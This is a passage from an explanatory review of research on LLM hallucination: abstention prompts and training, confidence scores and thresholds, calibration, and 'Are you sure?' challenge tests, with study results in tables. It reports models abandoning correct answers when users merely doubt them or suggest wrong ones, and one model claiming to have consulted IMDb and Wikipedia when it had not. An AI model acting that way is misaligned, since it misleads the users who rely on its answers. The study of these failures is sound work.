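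Without the five principles, even a penalty of 100 points for a wrong answer had just as little effect. It should stop a model from answering unless it is more than 99% sure, but GPT-5 mini still answered 69% of the questions, the same share as with a penalty of 1, and about 42% of its answers were wrong in both cases. A reward of 40 points for abstaining, also tested without the principles, did change its behaviour. A correct answer earned at most 1 point, so the model should have abstained every time, but the published rates imply that it still answered about 43% of the questions.

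The prompt evidently makes the model more cautious without making it calculate. Removing one part at a time from the full prompt supports this reading:

| GPT-5 mini on PopQA | Questions answered | Wrong share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full I-CALM prompt | 56% | 36% |
| Without the stated rewards | 76% | 43% |
| Without the principles | 68% | 42% |
| Without the confidence score | 25% | 26% |

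The general principles reduced the share of questions the model answered by about 12 percentage points, although they include nothing about points or thresholds. One of them, the instruction to make no assumptions without evidence, lowered the share of wrong answers from 42% to 37% on its own. The confidence score made the model answer more often. Without it, the model abstained on three-quarters of the questions, including many it could have answered correctly.

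The results were weaker on harder questions. On SimpleQA Verified, GPT-5 mini abstained on 26% of questions under I-CALM, but 87% of its remaining answers were wrong, the same share as with the plain question. Even on PopQA, more than half of its answers about the least popular third of subjects were wrong. Zong and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt cannot compensate for facts a model has not stored.

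It is somewhat unclear which model they tested, because their appendix gives "openai/gpt-5.5" as the access name for GPT-5 mini. This is probably a mistake, since an accuracy of 13% on SimpleQA Verified fits a small model better than a leading one.

### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also train the model to say "I don't know". R-Tuning trains it on examples that pair questions it cannot answer with an admission of uncertainty. TruthRL uses reinforcement learning and gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. These points change the model's parameters, so they should have more influence than points described in a prompt.

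In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with TruthRL. They repeated the training with three rewards for abstaining, each corresponding to a different break-even confidence level. The table shows the share of questions that one of these models, Qwen3-8B, answered after training.

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Natural Questions | PopQA | TriviaQA |
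|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 50% | 20% | 79% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 20% | 78% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 46% | 19% | 77% |

Tripling the break-even confidence changed the share by no more than about four percentage points. The other two models were similar, except that Llama-3.1-8B's share on PopQA rose from 38% to 46% as the reward for abstaining increased. These mostly small changes are a problem for the remedy proposed by Kalai and colleagues, which relies on models adjusting to whatever threshold a test announces. They do not refute it, because TruthRL uses a single fixed reward in each training run and does not show the model a range of stated penalties.

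Training reduced errors mostly by helping the models answer more questions correctly. It did not make them better at choosing when to abstain. Zhang and colleagues compared each TruthRL model with its untrained version, using a cut-off outside the model to withhold the same number of answers. The untrained versions had wrongly answered about 84% of the questions on which the trained models abstained, compared with 85% of the questions withheld by a cut-off based on semantic entropy.

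Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the models only to answer correctly, with a reward of −1 for anything else, and used a cut-off outside the model to decide when to abstain. When both methods answered the same number of questions, their best version's share of wrong answers was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. For Qwen3-8B, the average gap was five points. On PopQA, 25% of that model's answers were wrong, compared with 31% under TruthRL with the reward for abstaining set at 0. Users can also change the cut-off without retraining the model.

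### Models that decline half the questions

Some commercial models abstain often without any special prompt. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models released by 2025 on questions about random Wikidata entries. Each question asks for an overview of about 200 words that includes three particular facts, such as Robin Williams's occupation, place of birth and children. GPT-oss-20B declined 56% of the questions, GPT-5 mini 50% and Claude Sonnet 4 49%.

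An automatic filter first compared each response with the subject's Wikipedia description and counted a poor match as a hallucination. Robertson and colleagues report these hallucinations as a share of the questions the model did not decline. By that measure, GPT-5 mini (7.7%) did slightly better than the larger GPT-5 (8.2%). Converting the rates to 1,000 questions gives a different picture:

| Model | Declined | Hallucinated | Matched the subject |
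|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4 | 215 | 781 |
| GPT-5 mini | 497 | 39 | 465 |
| GPT-5 | 101 | 74 | 826 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 494 | 66 | 440 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 559 | 218 | 222 |

GPT-5 gave 361 more matching answers than GPT-5 mini, but also about 35 more hallucinations. GPT-4.1 mini, from the previous generation, gave 316 more matching answers than GPT-5 mini but hallucinated over five times as often. Whether GPT-5 mini is the better model depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

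Frequent abstention isn't a sign of good judgment either. GPT-oss-20B declined more questions than any other model, and about half of its remaining answers were still hallucinations. Llama-3.1-8B, however, declined far more questions than Gemma-2-9B without matching the subject less often. Both matched it in 38.8% of their responses, but Llama declined 31% of the questions and hallucinated on 30%, while Gemma declined under 3% and hallucinated on 59%.

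The counts are approximate because the filter agreed with human judges only 79% of the time, and a match does not mean that every fact was right. In a second check of the answers that passed, even GPT-5 got about a quarter of the requested facts wrong or left them out.

### Three grades and several hallucination rates

SimpleQA's three grades (correct, incorrect and not attempted) record abstentions separately from errors, but researchers still have to decide how to combine the grades. The table compares models A and B with an invented model C, which answers only the 20 questions that are easiest for it and abstains on the other 80.

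| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 64 | 20 |
| Incorrect | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| Not attempted | 40 | 0 | 80 |
| Incorrect share of attempted questions | 0% | 36% | 0% |
| Incorrect share of questions not answered correctly | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| SimpleQA F-score | 75 | 64 | 33 |
| Correct minus incorrect | 60 | 28 | 20 |

Models A and C both have a hallucination rate of zero, but C gives only a third as many correct answers. A low rate means little unless the developer also reports the number of correct answers.

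The SimpleQA F-score separates the two models because it also counts correct answers as a share of all questions. But it still rewards some guessing. The score is twice the number of correct answers divided by the sum of attempted questions and all questions, so attempting one more question raises it on average if the chance of being right is more than half the current score. For example, a model with an F-score of 64 gains from any guess that has more than a 32% chance of being right.

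The last row shows how the company Artificial Analysis calculates the index for AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. Each correct answer adds a point, each incorrect one subtracts a point, and abstentions count as 0. This is the penalty rule with t = 0.5. The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model that gets as many answers wrong as right scores 0.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate for this test, which is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it doesn't answer correctly. The website Live in the Future reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had the highest accuracy of any model up to then, 57%, and a hallucination rate of nearly 90%. That rate applies only to the 43% of questions the model didn't answer correctly, so it gave wrong answers to up to about 39% of all questions. It abstained on about one question in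 20, and its index would be about 20.

If a model had the same 57% accuracy but abstained on half of the remaining questions, its hallucination rate would be 50% and its index about 35. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading would give both models the same score.

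## Rejecting answers below a confidence threshold

With a confidence threshold, the model answers every question and a program computes a confidence score for each answer. The program then withholds any answer that scores below a cutoff chosen by the evaluator. If the model is instead allowed to say "I don't know", the model determines when to say it, and Zong and colleagues found that the stated penalty hardly affected when GPT-5 mini did so.

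### Three scores for one answer

Suppose a model again names Sachin Kundalkar as the director of *The White Suit*. The numbers in this example are invented.

The first score is sequence likelihood, the product of the answer's token probabilities. If the model writes the name as four tokens with probabilities of 0.30, 0.95, 0.50 and 0.98, the product is about 0.14. To correct for the length of an answer with n tokens, researchers usually take the nth root:

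length-corrected likelihood = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

The fourth root of 0.14 is about 0.61. Perplexity, a common measure, is 1 divided by this corrected figure, so high perplexity means low confidence.

The correction can overstate the model's confidence in an answer. Here the model gave a probability of only 0.30 to the first token of the name. Two of the other three tokens mostly just finish words already begun, so they raise the average without making Kundalkar more likely to be the director. Sequence likelihood also depends on wording. A model can put almost all its probability on one answer but split it between phrasings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

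Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced a score that depends less on wording. The model first proposes an answer. A second prompt then shows it the question with that answer and asks whether the answer is true, and P(True) is the probability it gives to the reply "True". Models compute a raw number, called a logit, for every possible next token. If the logit is 1.2 for "True" and 0.4 for "False", the difference z is 0.8, and:

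P(True) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)) ≈ 0.69

Kadavath and colleagues tested models of up to 52 billion parameters on TriviaQA and several other tasks, including arithmetic and programming. P(True) distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and larger models did better. Results improved further when the prompt included several other answers the model had sampled for the same question. Models tended to rate their own answers as plausible, which was a weakness of the method.

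Verbalized confidence is simpler still, because the model's reply includes it. In their SimpleQA experiments, Wei and colleagues asked models for a best guess and a confidence percentage. This works even when a company does not release token probabilities, but the percentage is generated text like the rest of the reply, so it need not match the model's probabilities.

| Score | Calculation | Value |
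|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.30 × 0.95 × 0.50 × 0.98 | 0.14 |
| Length-corrected likelihood | Fourth root of 0.14 | 0.61 |
| P(True) | Logit difference of 0.8 | 0.69 |
| Verbalized confidence | The model writes "90%" | 0.90 |

A cut-off of 0.65 would reject this false answer under the first two scores and accept it under the other two, so a cut-off is meaningful only for a specific score.

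### Moving the cut-off through ten answers

The next table lists ten hypothetical answers in order of confidence, six right and four wrong. Each row shows the results of setting the threshold just below that answer, so that the program releases that answer and all those above it and rejects the rest.

| Confidence | Answer | Share answered | Wrong share of released answers | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
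| 0.97 | Right | 10% | 0% | 44% | 100% |
| 0.94 | Right | 20% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.91 | Wrong | 30% | 33% | 43% | 75% |
| 0.86 | Right | 40% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.80 | Right | 50% | 20% | 60% | 75% |
| 0.72 | Right | 60% | 17% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.61 | Wrong | 70% | 29% | 67% | 50% |
| 0.50 | Right | 80% | 25% | 100% | 50% |
| 0.38 | Wrong | 90% | 33% | 100% | 25% |
| 0.20 | Wrong | 100% | 40% | – | 0% |

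With the cut-off just below 0.50, the program rejects two answers, both wrong, so precision is 100% and recall is 50%. Raising it to just below 0.72 catches a third wrong answer but also rejects a right one. To catch the fourth wrong answer, which has a confidence of 0.91, the program must reject eight answers, four of them right.

The two middle columns show what each cut-off means for the user. Researchers call the share of questions answered "coverage" and the share of released answers that are wrong "risk". A risk-coverage curve plots one against the other. Risk should fall as the cut-off rises and coverage shrinks. In the example, it falls from 40% to 17% as coverage drops from 100% to 60%, but then climbs to 33% at 30% coverage because the program withholds right answers while still releasing the confident error. With thousands of answers the curve would be smoother, but confident errors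 would still keep risk high at low coverage.

### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score is calibrated if its values match how often the answers are right, so 80% of the answers with a confidence of 80% should be right. AUROC measures how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. In the table above, the right answer has the higher confidence in 19 of the 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so AUROC is 0.79.

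A confidence score can be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones, or the reverse. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and reports 60% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but no cut-off can separate its right and wrong answers, and its AUROC is 0.5. Another model with the same accuracy reports 99% for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one. It is very poorly calibrated, but a cut-off of 98.5% would reject every wrong answer and keep every right one.

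If an evaluator chooses the cut-off by trying several on questions with known answers, the confidence scores only need to rank correct answers above wrong ones. Calibration matters when the cut-off is meant as a probability, as in the rule from Kalai and colleagues that a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above t.

Calibration is also much easier to fix. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, had the open model Qwen3-14B answer TriviaQA questions and computed P(True) for each answer. They then replaced the logit difference z with αz + β, choosing α and β to fit 500 separate questions with known answers. This rescaling changes the P(True) values but doesn't change their order if α is positive.

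They measured the effect with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. On 1,784 answers, the rescaling improved the Brier score from 0.314 to 0.189 and left AUROC unchanged at 0.779. Reporting 50% for every answer would score 0.25, so the raw P(True) values were less accurate as probabilities than a constant 50%, though they ranked the answers fairly well. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues similarly found that adding worked examples to the P(True) prompt improved calibration more than AUROC.

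### High stated confidence in wrong answers

In their October 2026 study, Kim and colleagues tested models from several families with an adapted version of SimpleQA's confidence prompt, on about 5,000 TriviaQA questions and 4,300 SimpleQA questions. The models consistently gave high confidence scores to wrong answers. When they declined to answer, the score was almost always near zero. Kim and colleagues conclude that the score adds little to what the wording of the reply already shows.

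Other experiments also found overconfidence. In *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024), every model's accuracy was lower than its stated confidence when that confidence was above 50%, though the larger Qwen2.5 models were better calibrated than the smaller ones. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) covers models from six companies on question-answering tasks that are not closed-book. Of the models' 167 wrong answers, 120 (72%) had a stated confidence of 80 or more, though the share fell to about half under a provisional rescoring that counted fewer answers as wrong.

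A model that is highly confident in its errors is poorly calibrated, but its confidence scores could still rank answers well if correct answers scored even higher. Wei and colleagues found that the accuracy of OpenAI's models rose with their stated confidence. But *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on a task about the ages of authors, and for five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher for wrong answers. That task is very different from trivia, so the result shows only that we can't assume confidence scores will rank answers usefully.

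Kim and colleagues also ran seven published uncertainty-based detectors. The detectors' average error score was 0.61 on questions that the model never answered correctly under any wording but where at least one response expressed doubt, compared with only 0.43 on wrong answers that a different wording or setting corrected. The detectors therefore responded most strongly where the model might have expressed doubt anyway.

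### Training the model or filtering its answers

Terven and colleagues also compared thresholds with training a model to abstain. They started all their systems from Qwen3-14B and scored them all with the same rule. At a threshold τ, a right answer earns 1 − τ points, a wrong one loses τ, and an abstention earns 0. This is the rule from Kalai and colleagues with every score multiplied by 1 − τ.

For the first approach, Terven and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the model to answer or reply "IDK" at thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90. They tried four versions of the training and ran each three times. For the second, the original model gave its best answer to every question, and a separate step decided whether to release it. The simplest filter used P(True), with or without the rescaling. A more elaborate one, the learned selector, was a copy of the model with a small set of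 added parameters. They trained these parameters to predict whether an answer was right, using 8,000 answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions.

The tests used 2,000 other TriviaQA questions and 500 from Natural Questions, with confidence thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. The table combines the two thresholds and shows the best of the four trained versions. Points are per 1,000 questions.

| Method | TriviaQA answered | Wrong share | Points | Natural Questions answered | Wrong share | Points |
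|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −141.2 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −278.6 |
| Best version trained to abstain | 27.6% | 22.1% | +9.1 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −22.5 |
| P(True), raw | 71.0% | 35.7% | −75.2 | 50.7% | 70.4% | −229.4 |
| P(True), calibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | +24.2 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −30.8 |
| Learned selector, calibrated | 30.9% | 14.5% | +42.5 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −12.0 |
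| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, filtering answers by uncalibrated P(True) did worse than answering no questions at all. Calibration made it do better than that without changing how it ranked answers. The learned selector, trained on 8,000 labelled answers, did better still because it ranked answers more accurately, with an AUROC of 0.852. Using the same labelled answers only to rescale P(True) brought no further gain.

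Averaged over the two thresholds, coverage rose from 20% with the calibrated filter to 31% with the selector, and most of that rise came from the stricter threshold. At 0.65, both answered about 40% of the TriviaQA questions, and 23% of the filter's answers were wrong, compared with 16% of the selector's. At 0.85, the filter released only two answers out of 2,000, both right, because calibrated P(True) almost never rose that high. The selector answered 21% of the questions at that threshold, and 11% of its answers were wrong.

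The filters also responded far more to the threshold. On 200 TriviaQA questions, the original model answered 78% of them when the prompt set a threshold of 0.60 and 75% when it set 0.95. Between the same two thresholds, the share answered fell from 30% to 25% for the best trained version and from 46% to 1% for the selector. The share of the selector's answers that were wrong fell from 16% to zero.

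One possible reason is the training method, which compares the reward for each sampled response with the average reward for the others. If none of the responses to a question abstains, a higher threshold lowers every reward by the same amount, so the comparison stays the same and the model gets no signal that mistakes now carry a larger penalty. Terven and colleagues don't claim that this caused their result. Each training run used only 504 questions, and the differences between versions changed direction from run to run, so the experiment does not show that training a model to abstain must fail. It is consistent with the findings of Zhang and colleagues, who also got better results from an outside cut-off than from rewards for abstaining.

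An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched a reference answer or alias. A reviewer working from labels proposed by ChatGPT checked 150 responses, and judged 40 of the 62 that had been marked wrong to be correct. The sample was not random, so this is not an error rate for the whole test. Correcting those labels reduced the selector's lead over calibrated P(True) on TriviaQA only from 18.3 to 18.0 points. But the selector also learned from exact-match labels, so part of its lead may come from predicting which answers match the reference wording.

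### What reasoning does to the cues

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step before it answers, often makes answers more accurate. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested how it affects hallucination detectors.

The experiments combined eight detectors, three reasoning prompts, four models, four datasets and two ways of marking answers, giving 768 comparisons of reasoning with direct answering. AUROC fell in 440 of them, or 57%. About half would fall by chance if reasoning made no difference, so the effect is real but far from universal. The table shows typical falls for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA with the plain "think step by step" prompt, with answers marked by matching their text against the reference.

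| Detector | AUROC, direct answer | AUROC, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, contradictions between samples | 0.822 | 0.779 |
| SelfCheckGPT, model judges the samples | 0.772 | 0.693 |
| Perplexity | 0.756 | 0.699 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.644 | 0.594 |

The model's score on the questions rose from 79.4% to 81.6% at the same time. Reasoning therefore removed a few errors and made the rest harder to find.

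In one TriviaQA example, a model named the wrong film as Walter Matthau's first. When prompted to reason, it still answered incorrectly, but it cited "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia", which it had not consulted, and its verbalized confidence rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Text a model has just written to support an answer can raise its confidence in the same way as real evidence.

Reasoning may also cause some of the loss by correcting low-confidence errors, which are the easiest to detect. In a preliminary test on multiple-choice science questions, reasoning raised Llama's accuracy from 90.5% to 97.7%, removing about three-quarters of the errors, while the AUROC of its answer probabilities fell from 0.860 to 0.774. If the removed errors were mostly low-confidence ones, AUROC would fall even if the model's confidence in the remaining errors had not changed. This explains less of the loss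 on TriviaQA, where few errors disappeared.

Cheng and colleagues' TriviaQA results do not fit well with their conclusion that detectors based on comparing several samples withstand reasoning best. When they marked answers by text matching, the AUROC of SelfCheckGPT's contradiction version, which compares samples, fell in all 12 combinations of model and reasoning prompt, and that of perplexity fell in 10. When they marked answers by similarity of meaning, the counts were 9 and 3. The size of the effect thus depends heavily on which answers count as wrong. For the one model built for reasoning, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, perplexity was close to useless on text-matched TriviaQA answers even without reasoning, with an AUROC of 0.54.

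### Why a cut-off may fail elsewhere

A cut-off that works on one dataset can release too many wrong answers on another where the model is wrong more often, even if the score ranks answers equally well on both. Suppose 40% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones pass the cut-off. On an easy dataset with 200 wrong answers in 1,000, 320 right answers and 20 wrong ones pass, so about 6% of the released answers are wrong. On a hard dataset with 750 wrong answers in 1,000, 100 right answers and 75 wrong ones pass, so about 43% of the released answers are wrong.

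Terven and colleagues saw this kind of failure when they applied the constants fitted on TriviaQA to Natural Questions. At a threshold of 0.65, at least 65% of the released answers should have been right, but with calibrated P(True) only 37% were. Exact matching understates this accuracy, but the ranking also got worse, with AUROC falling from 0.779 to 0.648. Every method in their main comparison scored below zero on Natural Questions, so a system that never answered would have scored higher. The likelihood threshold that Cohen and colleagues tuned in 2023 may have failed in a similar way.

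Kadavath and colleagues found the same weakness in a score they called P(IK), for "I know". They trained a model to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. After training on TriviaQA, P(IK) still helped identify which arithmetic and programming questions the model could answer, but its values no longer matched the model's success rates.

Changing the model can invalidate a cut-off too. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* found that average stated confidence differed widely and reliably between models but indicated little about individual answers. A cut-off of 85% could therefore reject most answers from a model that usually reports 80% and accept nearly all answers from one that usually reports 95%, whatever their accuracy. Further training of the same model can have a similar effect. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback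 looked poorly calibrated, but a simple rescaling corrected most of the problem.

An evaluator can refit the threshold on a few hundred graded answers to questions like those the system will receive. Refitting makes the confidence scores match the new success rates, but it cannot separate wrong answers from right ones that score the same. Wrong answers can score that high when a model gives the same wrong answer every time.

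## What happens when a model is asked "Are you sure?"

Chatbot users can seldom see token probabilities or set a cut-off, so when they doubt an answer, they are more likely to ask "Are you sure?" and see whether the model keeps it.

Researchers use "Are you sure?" in two ways. When they use it to detect errors, the model should change its wrong answers and keep its right ones, so they count each change as a rejection of the original answer. When they use it as a stress test, they measure how many right answers the model keeps when a user expresses doubt but offers no new facts. A model that never changes an answer gets a perfect score on the stress test, but the question detects none of its errors.

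Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) introduced this stress test, the FlipFlop experiment, in *Are You Sure?*. They tested ten models on seven classification tasks and challenged their answers with five different wordings. On average, the models changed 46% of their answers and their accuracy fell by about 17 percentage points.

The question is also a poor detector of wrong answers. After a plain "Are you sure?", the models changed 36% of their wrong answers and 25% of their right ones, which gives an AUROC of about 0.56. GPT-4 was more selective, changing 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones across all five wordings. But about 88% of its first answers were right, so in 1,000 answers it would change about 35 wrong ones and 92 right ones, a precision of about 28%. The yes-or-no version that Cohen and colleagues tried on ChatGPT was more precise but missed most of the errors.

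### Four commercial and open models under challenge

In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) apply the test to later models. Their Certainty Robustness Benchmark uses 200 mathematics and reasoning questions from LiveBench, a test set designed to keep its questions out of training data. These questions differ from trivia because a model can redo a calculation but cannot work out a name it can't recall.

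Each model answered every question once. Saadat and Nemzer then sent three follow-ups, each in a separate copy of the conversation: "Are you sure?", "You are wrong!" and a request for a confidence level from 1 to 100. The table shows how many right answers became wrong ("lost") and how many wrong answers became right ("repaired").

| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": lost | Repaired | "You are wrong!": lost | Repaired |
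|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 6 | 30 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 10 | 93 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

GPT-5.2 lost 54% of its right answers after a question that did not claim there was a mistake, and its accuracy halved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept nearly all of its right answers after the same question but lost 71% of them after "You are wrong!". Gemini 3 Pro lost few right answers after either message.

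Saadat and Nemzer combine the two turns in a robustness score. A question earns 2 points if both answers are right and 1 if only one is, and they divide the total by 4 to get a score out of 100. This is the same as averaging the model's accuracy before and after the challenge. A model that changes 50 right answers to wrong ones and 50 wrong answers to right ones gets the same score as if it had changed nothing, so the score does not reflect the instability the benchmark is meant to measure.

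### Why precision cannot be computed

If a changed answer counts as a rejection, precision is the share of changed answers that were originally wrong. Saadat and Nemzer report the wrong answers that became right, but not the wrong answers that changed to other wrong answers. Those changes would also be correct rejections, because the original answers were wrong.

GPT-5.2 gave 67 wrong answers and corrected six. If none of the other 61 changed, the detector rejected 78 answers, six of them wrong, for a precision of 8%. If all 61 changed to other wrong answers, it rejected 139 answers, 67 of them wrong, for a precision of 48%. Rejecting answers at random would give a precision of 33.5%, so GPT-5.2's changes could be better or worse than chance at identifying errors.

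The same calculation gives a range for each model after "Are you sure?":

| Model | Possible precision | Possible recall | Precision of random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78–94% | 23–100% | 15.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8–48% | 9–100% | 33.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53–88% | 14–100% | 34.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 67–95% | 9–100% | 63.5% |

For the other three models, even the lowest possible precision is above chance. A changed answer from Gemini 3 Pro was a useful warning, although this rests on only nine known changes. For Llama 4 Scout, the lowest possible precision is too close to chance to show much.

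Saadat and Nemzer score each model by adding its stated confidence for each right answer, subtracting it for each wrong one and dividing the total by 200. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score, 69.0, which they take as a sign of good calibration. But the score mostly reflects accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro got 169 answers right and 31 wrong, and a model with the same results would also score 69.0 if it reported a confidence of 100 every time.

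GPT-5.2 scored 42.7, whereas always reporting a confidence of 100 would have scored 33. If it gave a number every time, its average confidence must have been at least 29 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones. So its stated confidence helped to separate them, even though "Are you sure?" made it abandon more than half of its right answers. On these questions, asking GPT-5.2 for a confidence number would have been safer than asking whether it was sure.

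### A challenge with and without an answer

Users who express doubt often also suggest an answer, so the model could be reacting to the suggestion, the disagreement or both. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separates the two. It is a single-author preprint that covers mostly small open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters in the main tests.

In the central experiment, Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 TriviaQA questions, 119 of them correctly. Tran kept each first answer the same and continued the conversation with one of several messages, such as the "empty" challenge, "I think that's wrong".

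| Second message | Wrong answers repaired (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Request to answer again | 0 | 5 |
| Agreement, then the same request | 2 | 8 |
| Challenge without an answer | 12 | 71 |
| Right answer, no challenge | 57 | 10 |
| Right answer with a challenge | 65 | 15 |
| Wrong answer, no challenge | 1 | 77 |
| Wrong answer with a challenge | 0 | 30 |

The empty challenge cut the number of right answers from 119 to 60. As with GPT-5.2, the table leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another, so precision can only be placed between 14% and 53%, compared with about 41% for random rejection.

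Supplying the right answer repaired most errors whether or not the user also objected. The model did not need to recognise the right answer to do this, because it followed wrong suggestions as well. A plain wrong suggestion even cost it more right answers than the same kind of suggestion with an objection attached, so disagreement was not necessary. (The right answers apparently lost after a correct suggestion were mostly marking errors, according to Tran.)

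The result held across 27 everyday paraphrases of the messages. Those without an answer repaired an average of 2.6% of items, compared with 27.5% for those with the right answer. For example, "I think you might be off" repaired 4.5%, while "I think it's" followed by the right answer repaired 29.5%.

The request to answer again discouraged corrections, because it included an instruction not to change the answer unless the model was sure it had been wrong. With a shorter request, "Again, briefly", the model corrected four errors and lost 12 right answers. The challenge caused far more changes, but this result shows that wording matters even when the model is simply asked to answer again.

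### The 81 errors that survived one more request

None of Qwen2.5-7B's 81 wrong answers became right after the first request to answer again. Tran then tried other messages on the same 81 items. Repeating the request up to the fifth turn corrected two answers, and continuing to the tenth corrected one more. Starting a fresh chat with only the original question corrected none, and an "I don't know" message corrected five. Supplying the right answer corrected between 75% and 95%, depending on the wording.

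The fresh-chat result is weaker than it looks because Tran used greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most probable next token. The same model given the same prompt should therefore produce the same answer again. Using random sampling in the fresh chat would better test whether the model could produce the right answer on another attempt.

Later tests on other questions and models supported the main finding. They covered 230 persistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B, 160 by Llama-3-8B, 139 by Mistral-7B and 61 by Qwen2.5-32B. Under the planned marking, no message without an answer repaired as many as 15% of the errors, the limit Tran had set in advance. Plainly stating the right answer repaired between 72% and 92%. Mistral's 72% is too high because the automatic marking accepted replies that mentioned the right answer but rejected it. When another model marked the replies, the figure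 was 55%.

Tran also told Qwen2.5-7B, at the third turn, to reply "ABSTAIN" if it was not confident. The model did so for 94% of the 81 persistent errors, but also for 62% of the 114 answers that had stayed correct.

| | Abstained | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent errors | 76 | 5 | 81 |
| Stable right answers | 71 | 43 | 114 |
| Total | 147 | 48 | 195 |

If an abstention counts as a rejection, recall is 94% and precision is 52%. F1 is about 67, compared with 59 for rejecting everything. Only about 10% of the remaining answers are wrong, down from 42% of all answers, but nearly two-thirds of the right answers are rejected too. The abstentions gave some information about which answers were wrong, but Qwen2.5-7B abstained too readily for the high recall to be impressive.

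The option also did not correct any of the persistent errors. The model still answered five of them, all wrongly. Withholding the other 76 helps a user who wants to avoid false answers, but not one who wants the right answer.

### Four confidence scores on the same conversations

A challenge can change a model's confidence as well as its answer. Tran measured this with verbalized confidence, length-corrected likelihood, P(True) and a probe. A probe is a small statistical model that takes as input the language model's activations, the numbers the language model computes while producing an answer. Tran fitted the probe to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B's first answers were right, then applied it unchanged to later answers.

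The first three columns of numbers below show the average change in each score after a second message. The last two show AUROC for the first answers and for the answers given after a challenge that supplied a wrong answer.

| Score | Repeated request | Challenge with wrong answer | Challenge with right answer | AUROC before | AUROC after wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | −0.10 | −0.17 | −0.15 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
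| Length-corrected likelihood | +0.14 | +0.02 | +0.09 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Probe | +0.15 | −0.03 | +0.17 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| P(True) | +0.01 | −0.26 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Accuracy rose from 59.5% to 84.5% when the user supplied the right answer, but verbalized confidence fell. When the user merely asked again, accuracy hardly changed but likelihood rose, probably because an answer already in the conversation is easy to repeat. An evaluator could therefore conclude that the same exchange made the model less confident, more confident or neither, depending on which score they used.

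The probe's score rose by an average of 0.38 on answers that stayed wrong after the repeated request. The probe had learned to distinguish right first answers from wrong ones, but later it seemed to follow whichever answer the model kept. On questions not used to fit the probe, Tran found a similar rise for Qwen2.5-7B and a weaker one for Llama-3-8B, but no reliable rise for four other models. The exact pattern in the table is also specific to Qwen2.5-7B, although the scores disagreed on other models too.

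Before any challenge, three of the four scores ranked the first answers well, with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with about 0.66 for the abstentions in the previous experiment. For this model, scoring the first answer would have identified errors better than questioning that answer and letting the model abstain. After a challenge, the likelihood and the probe became much less useful, while P(True) ranked the answers as well as before.

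### Nine challenges in a row

A sceptical user may ask more than once. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of repeating the same message for nine turns after the first answer, using nearly 3,000 multiple-choice mathematical word problems from MathQA. The table gives accuracy at the first turn and at the later turn where it was lowest.

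| Repeated message | GPT-4.1 nano | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| "Think again" | 30.3% → 24.6% | 40.7% → 30.1% |
| "Are you sure?" | 31.6% → 26.8% | 41.4% → 36.4% |
| "You are wrong" | 31.5% → 19.1% | 41.0% → 29.1% |

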